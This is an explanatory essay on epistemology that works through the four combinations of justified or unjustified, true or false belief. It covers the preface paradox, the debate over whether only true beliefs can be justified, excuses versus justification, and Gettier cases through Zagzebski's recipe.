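# Justified true belief, unjustified true belief and justified false belief, and why justification matters for truth

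## Belief, truth and justification, and the ways they combine

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and the grounds people have for their beliefs. Epistemologists call a belief "justified" if the person holds it on adequate grounds. A belief can be true without being justified, or false even when the person has excellent reasons for it. Much of epistemologists' work concerns whether justified beliefs are more likely to be true, and what value justification has for someone who is already right.

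To believe a proposition is to accept it as true. A proposition is a claim that is either true or false, such as that the shop on the corner is open. Brian Barnett's textbook chapter *The Analysis of Knowledge* counts any confidence above the midpoint as belief, from a slight leaning to complete certainty. The midpoint is suspended judgment, and anything below it is disbelief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) reserves the word for outright belief, which is closer to having settled the question. A spectator who thinks the home team is the favourite but may well lose does not yet believe outright that it will win. The disagreement is partly verbal, because philosophers have a separate term, credence, for a degree of confidence. A credence is given as a number from 0 to 1, so someone who thinks rain is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 in rain.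 A credence of 0.7 is neither true nor false, so the division into true and false beliefs applies to outright belief.

Truth depends on how things are. Barnett starts from Aristotle's formula that a person speaks truly who says of what is that it is, or of what is not that it is not. The formula doesn't require that anyone be able to prove the statement. If someone flips a coin and nobody ever looks at how it landed, it may be true that it landed heads, even though no one can tell. Accepting a proposition doesn't make it true either. Ptolemy placed the earth at the centre of the universe, and calling this "true for him" only means that he believed it. If "true" meant "well supported by the evidence", a justified false belief would be impossible by definition, and there would be no need to investigate whether justification leads to truth.

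A belief is justified when a person holds it on adequate grounds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* gives the example of believing that the sky is blue. Someone who remembers seeing a blue sky has a good reason to believe this, while someone who is guessing or relying on a horoscope does not. A person can be justified in a belief without ever having argued for it. Most people have never defended the belief that five plus five equals ten and would hardly know how to begin, yet few philosophers would call it unjustified. Grounds can be too weak to justify a belief, though how strong they must be is an open question. If 51 per cent of the marbles in an urn are blue, that is only a slight reason to think the next one drawn will be blue. New information can also defeat grounds that were once good, as when a person who sees a rose-coloured flower discovers that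 she is wearing rose-coloured glasses.

### The four combinations

In 1952 the American philosopher Norman Malcolm compared several versions of a conversation about a walk. Verhaegh (2025), in *Justified True Belief*, a history of the modern definition of knowledge, recounts them. One friend wants to walk beside a flowing stream and fears that the local gorge is dry, and the other believes that it is not. Malcolm then varied the second friend's reasons and the state of the gorge. The table below adapts his example to four people, all of whom believe that there is water in the gorge today. Ruth and Owen believe it on a day when the stream is flowing, and Marta and Idris on a day when it is not. (Two days are necessary because the same proposition cannot be both true and false at once.)

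| | True: the stream is flowing | False: the gorge is dry |
|---|---|---|
| **Justified** | Ruth saw plenty of water there this morning. | Marta remembers that it rained three days ago, and water usually flows for at least that long after rain. |
| **Unjustified** | Owen has no particular reason. He just thinks so. | Idris wants a walk by a stream, and the thought of one pleases him. |

Ruth has a justified true belief, Owen an unjustified true belief, Marta a justified false belief and Idris an unjustified false belief. A change in the gorge can make a true belief false, or a false one true, without changing the believer at all. Malcolm made this point with two cases. In both, the friend saw a lot of water that morning and says so, but the walkers find water in only one. The evidence is the same in both cases, and they differ only in whether the belief is true.

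Marta's place in the table depends on fallibilism, the view that grounds can justify a belief without guaranteeing its truth. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers now widely accept this view. Barnett supports it by arguing that human beings are always subject to error, so demanding perfect grounds would leave nobody justified in believing anything. A determined sceptic would accept that result, so the argument does not refute scepticism.

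Philosophers also disagree about what makes grounds adequate, and so about which row some beliefs belong in. Internalism is the view that justification depends only on what is in, or accessible to, the believer's mind. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, for example, hold that a belief is justified when it is the attitude that best fits the person's evidence, which they take to consist of the person's own mental states. Externalism is the view that facts outside the mind can matter too. Externalists most often focus on reliability, the share of a method's resulting beliefs that are true. A method that yields ninety true beliefs and ten false ones has a reliability of 0.9.

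In Marta's case, an internalist like Conee or Feldman asks whether her belief that there is water fits what she remembers about the rain and the gorge. An externalist who cares about reliability asks how often people who reason from recent rain to a flowing stream are right. If the gorge does hold water that long in most weeks, both will count her as justified, even if it is dry on one afternoon.

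### True beliefs without justification

The simplest way to end up in Owen's position is to guess correctly. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William tosses a coin and feels sure, without any evidence, that it will land tails. It does. His belief was true, but his confidence had nothing to do with how the coin would fall. Such successes are not rare, since a person who guesses at a hundred flips of a fair coin can expect to be right about fifty times. Becoming convinced of a guess afterwards does not turn it into knowledge. Barnett imagines a quiz player who picks "druplets" as the name for the small bumps on a blackberry, persuades himself that he must be right, and says he knew it when the answer is revealed. His friend replies that he was just guessing.

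Wishful thinking differs from guessing in that the believer has a reason of a sort. A supporter may believe that her team will win because the thought makes her happy, but her happiness has no bearing on the score. If the team wins, her belief turns out true but is no better grounded. Barnett contrasts this with discovering that someone has rigged the match in the team's favour, which would spoil her pleasure but give her a real reason to expect a win. In *In Gettier's wake*, a survey of theories of knowledge, John Turri describes an imaginary guardian angel who makes a person's every wish come true, so that it is no accident when that person's wishful beliefs are correct. Turri reports that many philosophers still find it absurd to call such beliefs knowledge, so their objection cannot be only that wishful thinking often fails.

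The third way is to have good grounds for a belief but not use them. Ingrid, another character in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has a great deal of excellent evidence that a certain neighbourhood is dangerous, but she ignores it. She comes to believe that the neighbourhood is dangerous out of superstition, when a black cat crosses the street in front of her. Barnett gives a mathematical example of someone who knows a proof of the Pythagorean theorem but believes the theorem because he likes the word "Pythagorean".

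Epistemologists distinguish two kinds of justification. Propositional justification is having good enough grounds to believe something, whether or not one believes it on those grounds. Doxastic justification (from the Greek *doxa*, belief or opinion) is believing something because of the good grounds one has. Ingrid has only propositional justification, and William, with his coin, has neither kind. Someone who has strong evidence for a proposition but has never come to believe it also has only propositional justification. On one common account, propositional justification is more basic, and a belief is doxastically justified when the believer bases it on the grounds that propositionally justify it. The table's rows sort beliefs by doxastic justification, so Ingrid's belief goes beside Owen's if the neighbourhood is in fact dangerous.

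Her case complicates comparisons of how often justified and unjustified beliefs are true. The evidence she ignores suggests that the neighbourhood probably is dangerous, so her belief is likely to be true even though she holds it for a bad reason. But her belief doesn't depend on that evidence, since the cat would have led her to the same belief even if all the evidence had pointed to a safe neighbourhood.

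### The jury in the *Theaetetus*

The idea that a true belief can fall short in this way is very old. In Plato's *Theaetetus* (translated by Harold Fowler, 1921), the young mathematician Theaetetus proposes to Socrates that knowledge is true opinion, since true opinion is free from error and all its results are good. Socrates replies that orators and lawyers prove him wrong, because they make people hold whatever opinion the speaker likes by persuading them rather than teaching them. He asks Theaetetus to think of a trial for robbery or violence with no eyewitnesses, in which a water-clock limits the speeches. No one could teach the jurors the truth about such an event in so short a time, but a speaker can persuade them. If their verdict is correct, they have a true opinion but have still "judged without knowledge". Socrates concludes that this could not happen if true opinion and knowledge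 were the same.

The passage contains two reasons for denying that the jurors know. One is that the trial allows too little time to teach them, and the other is that only an eyewitness can know. Myles Burnyeat, a scholar of ancient philosophy, argued that these reasons clash, because a longer trial might solve the first problem but could not make the jurors eyewitnesses. Nawar (2013), in *Knowledge and True Belief at Theaetetus 201a–c*, replies that Socrates requires eyewitnesses only for matters that one can know in no other way. Nawar also finds the same fault behind both reasons. For Plato, people who see or learn something get it right through a capacity of their own, whereas people swayed by rhetoric are passive and are right because of the orator.

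It is less clear which row of the table the jurors belong in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats their belief as having insufficient grounds because it is the product of a lawyer's sophistry. Dutant (2015), in *The Legend of the Justified True Belief Analysis*, thinks nothing in the story suggests the jurors are unjustified. Socrates does call them "rightly persuaded", but he seems to mean only that the verdict is correct. His description of the orators' art is a better clue. Orators who can produce whatever opinion they like could have produced a false one just as easily, which favours the encyclopedia's reading, although the same argument would not apply to an honest speaker with sound testimony.

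### Knowledge as justified true belief

After the jury example, Theaetetus recalls having heard that knowledge is "true opinion accompanied by reason". Plato does not leave it there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus*, the dialogue rejects all three of the definitions of knowledge that it reviews and offers no replacement. Still, the phrase resembles what epistemologists now call the justified-true-belief analysis, or JTB. On this analysis a person knows a proposition if and only if

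1. the proposition is true,
2. the person believes it, and
3. the person is justified in believing it.

Ruth meets all three conditions, Marta fails the first, and Owen fails the third. Most epistemologists accept each condition as necessary, though some recognise a weaker sense of "know" that requires only true belief. Few now think that the three conditions are sufficient, because Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that a justified belief can be true by luck.

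Textbooks often present JTB as a view that stood for more than two thousand years until Gettier overthrew it. OpenStax's *Knowledge*, a chapter in an open textbook, calls it "the traditional account" and credits it to Plato. Laurence BonJour, whom Turri quotes, wrote in 2001 that from Descartes until about 1950, nearly every philosopher seriously interested in knowledge took some version of JTB for granted.

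Several historians reject this story. In *The Benefit to Philosophy of the Study of Its History*, Antognazza (2014) argues that the dominant Western tradition took knowledge and belief to differ in kind. She writes that for Aquinas, Descartes and Locke, knowing something meant seeing it with the mind or the senses, while believing it meant assenting without seeing. On that view a belief could be true and perfectly justified without being knowledge, since no amount of further support turns believing into seeing. Verhaegh examined nine English-language epistemology textbooks from 1899 to 1959 and found that they rarely tried to define knowledge. As late as 1949 the Oxford philosopher A. D. Woozley described the strict separation of knowledge from belief as the "traditional view". Verhaegh traces definitions like JTB to British discussions of the 1940s and 1950s involving A. J. Ayer, Woozley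 and Malcolm. Dutant dates the change in which view was called traditional to between 1960, when an encyclopedia entry by Gilbert Ryle still gave the older view, and 1967, when Anthony Quinton gave JTB in another encyclopedia.

The historians' negative claim looks well supported, though there is some evidence against it. Some scholars read Plato as defining knowledge in roughly this way, and Dutant leaves open whether Plato and Kant did. *A Neo-Russellian Defence of Knowledge as Justified True Belief* (2025) interprets Bertrand Russell as having accepted the definition in the *Theaetetus* well before Gettier wrote. But a handful of possible adherents over so long a period does not amount to a received view.

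They agree less about what the older view was. Dutant, unlike Antognazza, describes it as a view about a special kind of belief. On this view, which he calls Classical Infallibilism, knowing something meant having a belief with a discernible mark of truth, a feature that only true beliefs can have and that a sufficiently attentive person can always recognise. His model is Descartes's "clear and distinct" perception. Dutant suggests, as a bold hypothesis rather than an established result, that virtually every Western philosopher before 1950 thought of knowledge this way. If he is even partly right, the modern analysis lowered the standard for a knower's grounds. No false belief could have such a mark, but JTB accepts grounds in Ruth's case that are of a sort Marta could also have had for a false belief, on her way to a dry gorge.

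## Justified beliefs that are false

Marta had good reason to expect a flowing stream because it had rained recently, but she found the gorge dry. Her evidence made a flowing stream likely without ruling out a dry one.

### How good evidence misleads

Martin Smith gives an example in his review of a book by Clayton Littlejohn. On a midwinter day, after a forecast of snow, Agnes looks out of her cold office, sees white flakes settling on the ground and believes it is snowing. In fact, a film crew has set up a snow machine on the roof.

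The flakes would look the same to Agnes either way, so seeing them doesn't help her choose between the two explanations. Her belief is reasonable because snow is much more common than snow machines. Suppose snow outside her office is 499 times as common as a running snow machine. To update these odds, she should multiply them by how many times likelier the flakes are if it is snowing than if a machine is running. That number is 1, so the odds stay at 499 to 1. About one in every 500 people in her position who conclude that it is snowing will be wrong, however carefully they look. Agnes could go up and check the roof, but doing that every time she looked out of a window would leave her little time to form other beliefs.

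A physicist in 1760 who believed that Newton's law of gravitation held exactly and everywhere had far more evidence than Agnes. The law accounted for the tides and the orbits of the planets. French astronomers had used it to predict the return of Halley's comet, which passed closest to the sun in March 1759, about a month before the date they had calculated. But the physicist's belief was false. Einstein's general theory of relativity, which replaced Newton's law in 1915, gives almost the same predictions wherever gravity is weak and bodies move much more slowly than light, which covers nearly everything an eighteenth-century astronomer could measure. The best-known discrepancy, in the slow turning of Mercury's orbit, is about a hundredth of a degree per century, and astronomers did not identify it until 1859.

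Agnes could have thought of a snow machine and judged it unlikely, but the physicist could not have estimated the probability of a theory that nobody had yet conceived. His evidence favoured Newton's theory over every rival of the time, though it did not show that no better theory was possible. A more cautious colleague with the same evidence, who believed only that the law was very accurate for the planets, would have had a true belief. Whether the physicist's stronger belief was justified depends on how strong grounds must be, but a standard strict enough to rule it out would also rule out much of what scientists believe now.

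Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, suggests the collapse of old scientific certainties may help explain the appeal of fallibilism. His example is the belief that space is Euclidean, as in the geometry taught in schools. He thinks such episodes show only that people can be wrong about what they know.

### The paradox of the preface

An error that is unlikely in any one belief can be almost certain across many. Suppose that someone has 100 beliefs, each with a 0.95 chance of being true, and that they are independent, so that the truth of one makes no other more or less likely. The chance that all of them are true is 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times:

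0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, or about 0.6 per cent.

Suppose a person holds 100 justified beliefs, each with an independent 0.95 chance of being true. On average, five of them will be false. Even with only 14 such beliefs, it is more likely than not that at least one is false. For an even chance that all 100 are true, each would need about a 0.993 chance of being true.

Real beliefs are rarely independent. If all 100 came from one guidebook and were either all true or all false, the chance that all were true would rise to 0.95. The average number of errors would still be five, because in the other 5 per cent of cases all 100 would be false.

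This arithmetic lies behind a puzzle about books. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, began with the custom by which academic authors thank their colleagues and take responsibility for any remaining mistakes. Some go further and say that there are mistakes, as R. L. Wilder did in a 1952 textbook on the foundations of mathematics. Makinson thought that taking the blame was usually a ritual but that admitting to errors was often sincere. An author believes each statement in her book, or she would not have included it. But readers have found errors in her earlier books, so she also has good reason to believe that this one contains some. If the statements are s₁ to sₙ, she believes each of them and also believes

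not-(s₁ and s₂ and … and sₙ).

These beliefs cannot all be true, and she can see that they cannot. Yet each of them seems reasonable.

If a book makes 100 independent claims, each with a 0.95 probability of being true, the preface's claim that at least one of them is false has a probability of about 0.994. That makes it better supported than any single claim in the book. If the author gave it up, she would be ignoring her record of past mistakes. She could remove the inconsistency by dropping one of the book's claims, but she has no more reason to drop one than another. She would also still have good reason to believe that at least one of the remaining 99 is false, which would make her beliefs inconsistent again.

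Makinson's own tentative answer was that each of the author's beliefs is rational, but the set of them is not. He admitted the perhaps unwelcome consequence that she must change her beliefs if she wants a rational set. He did not say which ones she should change, and any change seems to make her beliefs fit her evidence less well.

Another response is to deny that the author may combine her beliefs. If she could infer from her justified belief in each claim that every claim in the book is true, she would be justified in believing something with a probability of 0.006. McGlynn (2019), in a review of Jessica Brown's *Fallibilism*, describes a similar response about knowledge as relatively popular. On this account, someone may know each of several premises and correctly deduce a conclusion without knowing the conclusion, because the small risks of error add up. McGlynn notes that Smith's kind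 of fallibilism avoids this result because it doesn't equate good justification with high probability. But *Justification, knowledge and normality* (2020) objects that Smith's approach gives the wrong result about prefaces, because an author who may combine her justified beliefs seems entitled to announce that her book has no errors.

Philosophers have often used the paradox to argue that a person can be rational and inconsistent at once, according to Jacquette (2008), in *Logic of the preface paradox*, who thinks there is a simple way to avoid the inconsistency. (Similar problems arise for someone who believes of each ticket in a large lottery that it will lose.)

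The preface also gives a short argument that some justified beliefs are false. If the book contains an error, one of the author's 100 claims is false. If it doesn't, the belief she states in the preface is false. So if all 101 beliefs are justified, at least one justified belief is false. Makinson's solution doesn't undermine this argument if rational beliefs are justified, because he accepts that each belief is rational on its own.

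### The view that only true beliefs are justified

A few philosophers reply that the 101 beliefs cannot all be justified. They hold that justification is factive, meaning that only true beliefs can be justified. Jonathan Sutton defended a version of this view in 2007. According to Conee's review of Sutton's *Without Justification*, the book's main thesis is that justified belief is knowledge. Since nobody can know a falsehood, no justified belief would be false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge-First Theories of Justification*, Sutton also argued that people understand justification only because they first understand knowledge.

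Littlejohn, in *Justification and the Truth-Connection* (2012), holds that a person justifiably believes something only when her reasons show that she is right. He treats knowledge and justification there as different achievements that both require truth, but in later papers he identifies justified belief with knowledge. Williamson measures justification by how probable the evidence makes a belief, so a false belief can be justified to some extent, but he holds that only knowledge is fully justified.

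Heil (2022), in *Finding Excuses for J=K*, illustrates the view that justified belief is knowledge with two visitors to a museum. Mary sees what looks like a piece of Victorian jewellery and believes that it is one. But the museum, warned of a robbery, has replaced the piece with an indistinguishable copy. Mark visits a few days later, when the original is back on display, and forms the same belief in the same way. His belief is knowledge, while Mary's is false. On this view, his belief is therefore justified and hers is not, although neither visitor could have told the two situations apart.

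The main argument for this conclusion concerns norms, the standards for what people should and should not believe. Littlejohn (2016), in *Objectivism and Subjectivism in Epistemology*, states it with two premises:

1. A belief is justified if and only if the person violates no norm of belief by holding it.
2. A person violates no norm of belief by holding it if and only if it is knowledge.

It follows that a belief is justified if and only if it is knowledge. The weaker norm that people should not believe falsehoods would be enough to show that no justified belief is false.

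In *Externalism Explained*, Littlejohn defends the knowledge norm by arguing that the distinctive function of beliefs is to provide people with reasons for what they think, feel and do. For example, a tenant must be convinced that her landlord has raised the rent, not merely suspect it, before she can be upset with him for raising it. If he didn't raise it, there is no such fact for her to respond to. Littlejohn concludes that a false belief cannot serve this function. He also argues that a person can act on a fact as a reason only if she knows it.

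Littlejohn also argues from practical duties. A judge should not sentence an innocent person, and he thinks this duty depends on what the defendant did. Suppose misleading evidence convinces a judge that she ought to sentence someone who is in fact innocent. If her belief were justified, she would be justified in believing she ought to do something she is required not to do. Littlejohn finds this unacceptable, so he denies that her belief is justified. He thinks a general norm against false belief best explains why it isn't, since beliefs about duty do not seem epistemically special.

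One could reply that the judge's duty depends on her evidence, so her belief that she ought to sentence the defendant is true. Littlejohn points out that if she learned of the mistake, she would owe the defendant something that a bystander would not. This supports his view but doesn't prove it, since people sometimes owe compensation for harm they were right to cause. For example, a driver who swerves through a fence to avoid a child still owes the owner for the fence.

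Littlejohn recognises that fallibilists can resist in other ways. They can say that a false belief is bad but violates no norm. They can accept an objective norm against false belief but say that justification concerns what people should believe from their own point of view. Or they can say that people sometimes justifiably believe what they should not. Fallibilists give up little by making the first reply, because a failure need not violate a norm: an archer who aims well but misses because of a sudden gust has broken no rule of archery.

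*Justification, conformity and the norm of belief* (2020) offers a different objection to the first premise. It argues that conforming to a norm is not enough for justification, because the believer must also conform for sufficient, undefeated reasons. That may be right, but adding this condition would not by itself make Mary's false belief justified.

### Believing what one admits one does not know

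Littlejohn gives another argument for the factive view. He thinks that no one could rationally believe that Custer died at Little Big Horn while also believing that she doesn't know he did. Someone who admits that she doesn't know something should stop believing it, though she may still think it likely. Sutton called propositions of this kind "known unknowns".

Littlejohn uses the example against the philosopher Crispin Wright, who suggested that people could give up their claim to knowledge in an area such as theoretical science and still be justified in their beliefs there. If Littlejohn is right, anyone who gave up the claim to knowledge would have to give up the beliefs too. He takes this to support the knowledge norm, because it explains why people who admit they don't know something should stop believing it.

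The argument doesn't apply to Agnes, who has not admitted any ignorance. She thinks that it is snowing and would say, if asked, that she knows it is. Littlejohn grants in his 2012 book that the orthodox view does not imply that people can ever tell, in a particular case, that they have justification without knowledge. In a later paper, *A justification for excuses*, he says that the easy part of his task is to show that recognised ignorance makes belief unreasonable, and the hard part is to show that ignorance nobody could have recognised also prevents justification. The preface writer is an intermediate case, because she admits that she doesn't know everything in her book but doesn't have to say of any particular claim, "This is true, but I don't know it."

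### Smith's objection about reasons

Smith admits that epistemologists rarely argue at length that false beliefs can be justified, but he thinks they have good grounds for assuming it. Someone who sees a friend with red eyes and tear-stained cheeks, and has no evidence to the contrary, is justified in believing that the friend is upset. If only true beliefs could be justified, this general claim would be false, because the friend might have been chopping onions. Philosophers could then say very little about which beliefs a given body of evidence justifies. Smith also finds it almost hypocritical to call Agnes's belief unjustified when anyone else at her window would have believed the same thing.

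He then examines in detail one of Littlejohn's arguments, which concerns what Littlejohn calls epistemic counterparts. These are possible people who share all the mental states that do not require anything to be true, such as experiences and beliefs but not knowledge. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A justified belief rests on a reason, and reasons are facts.
2. If someone justifiably believes P, she can come to justifiably believe some further claim, R, by deducing it from P.
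3. One of her counterparts, in a situation where P is true, justifiably believes R for the reason that P.
4. Counterparts who justifiably hold the same belief hold it for the same reason, so her own reason for R is also P.
5. Since reasons are facts, P is true.

Smith attacks step 4 with an example adapted from Littlejohn. Audrey believes that the Conservatives will do badly in an election because they overreached in budget negotiations, which she knows from an accurate news report. Her counterpart watches an identical report that is wrong. The counterpart's reason cannot be that the party overreached, because it didn't. Step 4 then implies that she has no reason at all, so her belief is unjustified. As Smith says, nobody who doubts that justification is factive would accept this. She does seem to have a reason, since it is a fact that the news reported the overreach.

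Littlejohn could defend step 4 by allowing only facts about a person's own mind to count as reasons, because counterparts share those facts. But then P could not be anyone's reason if it were an ordinary claim about the world, and step 3 would fail. Littlejohn also rejects that restriction. Smith's objection therefore defeats this argument, though he notes that it doesn't affect Littlejohn's other arguments, which start from different premises.

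### Excuse or justification

Anyone who says that Mary's belief is unjustified must explain why she seems to have done nothing wrong. Littlejohn and Williamson answer that she has an excuse. An excuse shows that she does not deserve blame for failing to meet the relevant standard, whereas a justification would show that she met it or had sufficient reason to depart from it.

Williamson compares the mistaken believer with a woman who promises to return a borrowed book, which a thief then steals. She did her best, but she promised to return the book, not just to try, so she has broken her promise with an excellent excuse. Williamson thinks people feel that Mary is as justified as Mark because the two have the same intellectual dispositions, and circumstances that make a skill harder to use do not make anyone less skilful. He sees this as a reason to think equally well of the two believers but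 not of their beliefs. Littlejohn similarly holds that Mary is justified as a person, because no one could reasonably expect more of her, but that her belief is not justified.

Jessica Brown, a defender of fallibilism, thinks that a careful but mistaken believer can be justified, not merely excused. Much of this debate concerns a brain in a vat that receives only false experiences, but her objections also apply to ordinary mistakes. In her *Replies* to critics, Brown (2022) rejects the suggestion that people confuse justified beliefs with merely blameless ones. She contrasts a scientist whose evidence supports her claim with someone who reaches a belief through a tempting fallacy and cannot understand that it is one. Neither deserves blame, but only the belief of the scientist, whom Agnes appears to resemble more, seems justified.

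Brown also argues that Williamson's account excuses the wrong people. In her example, as Heil describes it, Anna and Bertrand have each promised to collect their grandmother from the airport at Christmas. Anna has often driven the route, and it has never taken her more than an hour. She allows an hour and a half, but a pile-up gridlocks the town. Bertrand, busy flirting at an office party, assumes out of wishful thinking that half an hour will be enough. Both beliefs are false, and both people are usually careful to believe only what they know. On Williamson's account, as Heil reconstructs it, people have an excuse if they do what someone with that good disposition would do. But people with good dispositions occasionally lapse, so Bertrand's wishful thinking is also something such a person would do, and he has the same excuse as Anna.

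Williamson replies that he never intended to define an excuse precisely. Heil proposes a repair that requires an excusable belief to come from some particular way of gaining knowledge. This includes Anna's generalisation from many past drives but excludes Bertrand's wishful thinking. However, the repair may create a problem for Williamson. Dykstra notes in *What is the tertiary norm of belief?* that Williamson used cases like Bertrand's to argue that a belief is merely excused, not justified, by being what a well-disposed person would believe. Dykstra thinks a more careful statement of that standard excludes those cases. If so, Williamson needs some other reason to deny that meeting the standard justifies a belief.

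In his reply to Brown, Littlejohn distinguishes excuses from exemptions. Exemptions, such as infancy and insanity, show that someone could not be answerable for what she did. An excuse applies to a responsible person who lived up to reasonable expectations, so it can be a considerable compliment. Littlejohn thinks critics underrate excuses because they have exemptions in mind. The distinction weakens Brown's contrast with the fallacious reasoner, whose inability to see the fallacy looks more like grounds for an exemption.

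Littlejohn supports his position with a comparison from criminal law. One person uses force against a real attacker, and another, with similar information, uses it against a harmless man who looks like one. A bystander who knew the facts should help the first defender and stop the second. Littlejohn concludes that the second defender's action was excusable but not justified, even though he reasoned as well as the first. Careful thinking therefore does not guarantee a justified action, and Littlejohn sees no reason why it should guarantee a justified belief.

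The comparison is persuasive about the use of force, though Littlejohn acknowledges that some philosophers would call the second defender's action justified. Extending it to belief requires assuming that a justified belief also justifies the actions it makes reasonable. A fallibilist can reject this assumption and say that the defender was justified in believing that the man was dangerous but not in attacking him. The comparison is also weaker for beliefs like Agnes's, since she violates nobody's rights by thinking it is snowing.

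### What turns on the dispute

If justification is factive, no false belief is justified. Marta's false belief is then unjustified, like Idris's, even though she reasoned from recent rain and he just liked the idea of a stream. She plainly did better than he did, so defenders of the factive view have to distinguish them by calling her error excusable and his inexcusable. To that extent, the two sides make the same distinction under different names. Littlejohn allows that a more subjective sense of "justified" may fit beliefs like Marta's, though he thinks most of his critics reject his view for every sense of the word. The two sides still disagree about whether Marta should have believed what she did.

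The choice also affects what it means to say that justified beliefs are more likely to be true. On the factive view, this holds by definition, because only true beliefs count as justified. But Mary could not use the definition to check her belief, since she would first have to find out whether the jewellery was Victorian. The definition also doesn't show how often people with good but fallible evidence are right. That question remains whether we call their beliefs justified or merely excusable.

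## Justified beliefs that are true by luck

Suppose the rainwater has drained out of Marta's gorge, as before, but a farmer upstream has just emptied a pond into it, so this time she finds a flowing stream. Her belief is true, and her reasons for it are as good as they were, but the water didn't come from the rain she was relying on. Most epistemologists would deny that she knew there would be water. They call this a Gettier case, in which a justified belief is true by luck and so seems not to be knowledge.

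### Gettier's two cases

Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, needed only three pages to argue that justified true belief is not sufficient for knowledge. He made two assumptions:

1. A person can be justified in believing something false.
2. If a person is justified in believing P, deduces Q from P and accepts Q as a result, then she is justified in believing Q.

Philosophers who think that only true beliefs can be justified reject assumption 1. Assumption 2 is weaker than the principle that caused the preface writer's problem, because it covers only deductions from a single premise. Q is true whenever P is, so Q is at least as probable as P, and small risks of error do not add up.

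In one of Gettier's cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job at a company. Its president has assured Smith that Jones will get the job, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact the company is going to hire Smith, who also has ten coins in his pocket but doesn't know it. Smith's conclusion is true, and by assumption 2 he is justified in believing it. But he doesn't seem to know it, because he inferred it from the coins in Jones's pocket, while the coins in his own pocket make it true.

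In the other case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Jones has owned one for as long as Smith can remember and has just offered him a ride in a Ford. Smith also has a friend, Brown, and no idea where Brown is. He picks three place names at random and forms three statements:

- Either Jones owns a Ford, or Brown is in Boston.
- Either Jones owns a Ford, or Brown is in Barcelona.
- Either Jones owns a Ford, or Brown is in Brest-Litovsk.

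An "either-or" statement is true if at least one of its parts is, so all three follow from the claim that Jones owns a Ford. Smith sees this and accepts them. But Jones no longer owns a Ford and is driving a rented car, and Brown, by coincidence, is in Barcelona. Smith's belief about Barcelona is therefore justified and true, while his beliefs about Boston and Brest-Litovsk are false, although he has the same grounds for all three.

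Gettier noted that small changes to his cases would also refute two definitions of knowledge published at the time. Roderick Chisholm had required adequate evidence for a true belief, and A. J. Ayer had required "the right to be sure". Smith, the believer in Gettier's cases, meets both requirements but still lacks knowledge.

### Examples without the logic

Gettier cases can be much more ordinary than either-or statements with random place names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several that are older than Gettier's paper. Around 770 the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described people looking for water on a hot day. They take a mirage for water, but when they reach the spot, they find water under a rock. In the fourteenth century Peter of Mantua imagined someone who sees Plato running, mistakes him for Socrates and so believes that Socrates is running. Socrates really is running,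 but in Rome. In the early twentieth century Bertrand Russell gave the example of a person who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time.

Smith reasons from a false statement to a true one. Russell's clock-watcher may not reason at all, since people usually just look at a clock and believe what it shows. Later philosophers looked for cases where the person clearly infers nothing from a falsehood. In one, James sees what looks like a dog in a field. It is a robot that nobody could tell from a dog by sight, but a real dog is also in the field, hidden from James. His belief that there is a dog in the field is true, and he seems to have formed it just by looking.

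A justified belief can be true by luck even without an illusion, as in the barn facade case, which Carl Ginet devised and Alvin Goldman published in 1976. Henry doesn't know that he is driving through a county full of facades that look exactly like barns from the road. He happens to look at the only real barn in the county and believes that it is a barn. Unlike James, Henry is looking at the thing that makes his belief true, but he would have believed the same of any facade he passed.

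Henry's case is also evidence against two theories of knowledge that don't require justification. One defines knowledge as true belief produced by a reliable process. The other, in its simple form, defines it as true belief caused by the fact believed. Henry's eyesight is generally reliable, and a real barn caused his belief, so he would have knowledge under both theories.

### Zagzebski's recipe

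Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, pointed out that these stories contain two accidents. Bad luck comes between a well-grounded belief and the truth, and then unrelated good luck makes the belief true anyway. She turned the pattern into a recipe that works on any theory defining knowledge as justified true belief plus some further condition, X:

1. Take a belief that is justified and meets condition X but is false through bad luck.
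2. Add a second piece of luck that makes the belief true without affecting its justification or condition X.

Zagzebski applied this to Alvin Plantinga's theory that, roughly, a true belief is knowledge if it comes from faculties that are working properly, in a suitable environment, according to a design aimed at truth. She imagines a woman, also called Mary, whose eyesight is good but not perfect. Mary has often recognised her husband from fifteen feet away, in dim light, sitting in his usual chair in the living room. One evening the man in the chair is her husband's brother, who looks like him and who she has strong reason to think is in Australia. She believes that her husband is sitting in the living room. Her belief is false if he is elsewhere. If he is also in the room, sitting on the other side where she can't see him, her belief is true, but she still doesn't know that he is there.

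Plantinga might answer that Mary's faculties were not working well enough that evening. Zagzebski replies that Mary was no hastier or less attentive than on the evenings when she got it right. If her faculties were working too poorly for knowledge that evening, they were working too poorly on those evenings as well, and people know far less than Plantinga supposed.

Whatever X is, if it does not guarantee truth, a belief can be justified and meet X but still be false. A stricter X makes such beliefs rarer, but step 1 requires only one, which a second accident can turn into a Gettier case.

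Zagzebski illustrates this with a condition popular in the 1960s and 1970s, that nothing more the person might learn would undermine her belief. If "nothing" means no truth at all, the condition guarantees truth, because someone with a false belief could always learn something that counts against it. If it means only that no such evidence is within reach, a false belief can meet the condition. Dr Jones has a patient with all the symptoms of virus X and very high levels of antibodies against it. No other known virus fits, and she has no access to any significant evidence against her diagnosis. But an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies are left over from an old infection, because this patient's body keeps making them for unusually long. Her diagnosis is justified and meets the condition, but it is false. The last step in the recipe is to add that the patient has also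 just caught virus X, too recently for it to have affected his symptoms or his blood, which makes the diagnosis true by luck.

The recipe works only if we can change the facts in step 2 without affecting X. Someone could add a condition that prevents this, such as "if the belief is true, it is not true by luck". Every false belief trivially meets that condition, but a belief made true by the second accident violates it. However, a theory with this condition explains little until someone says what luck is.

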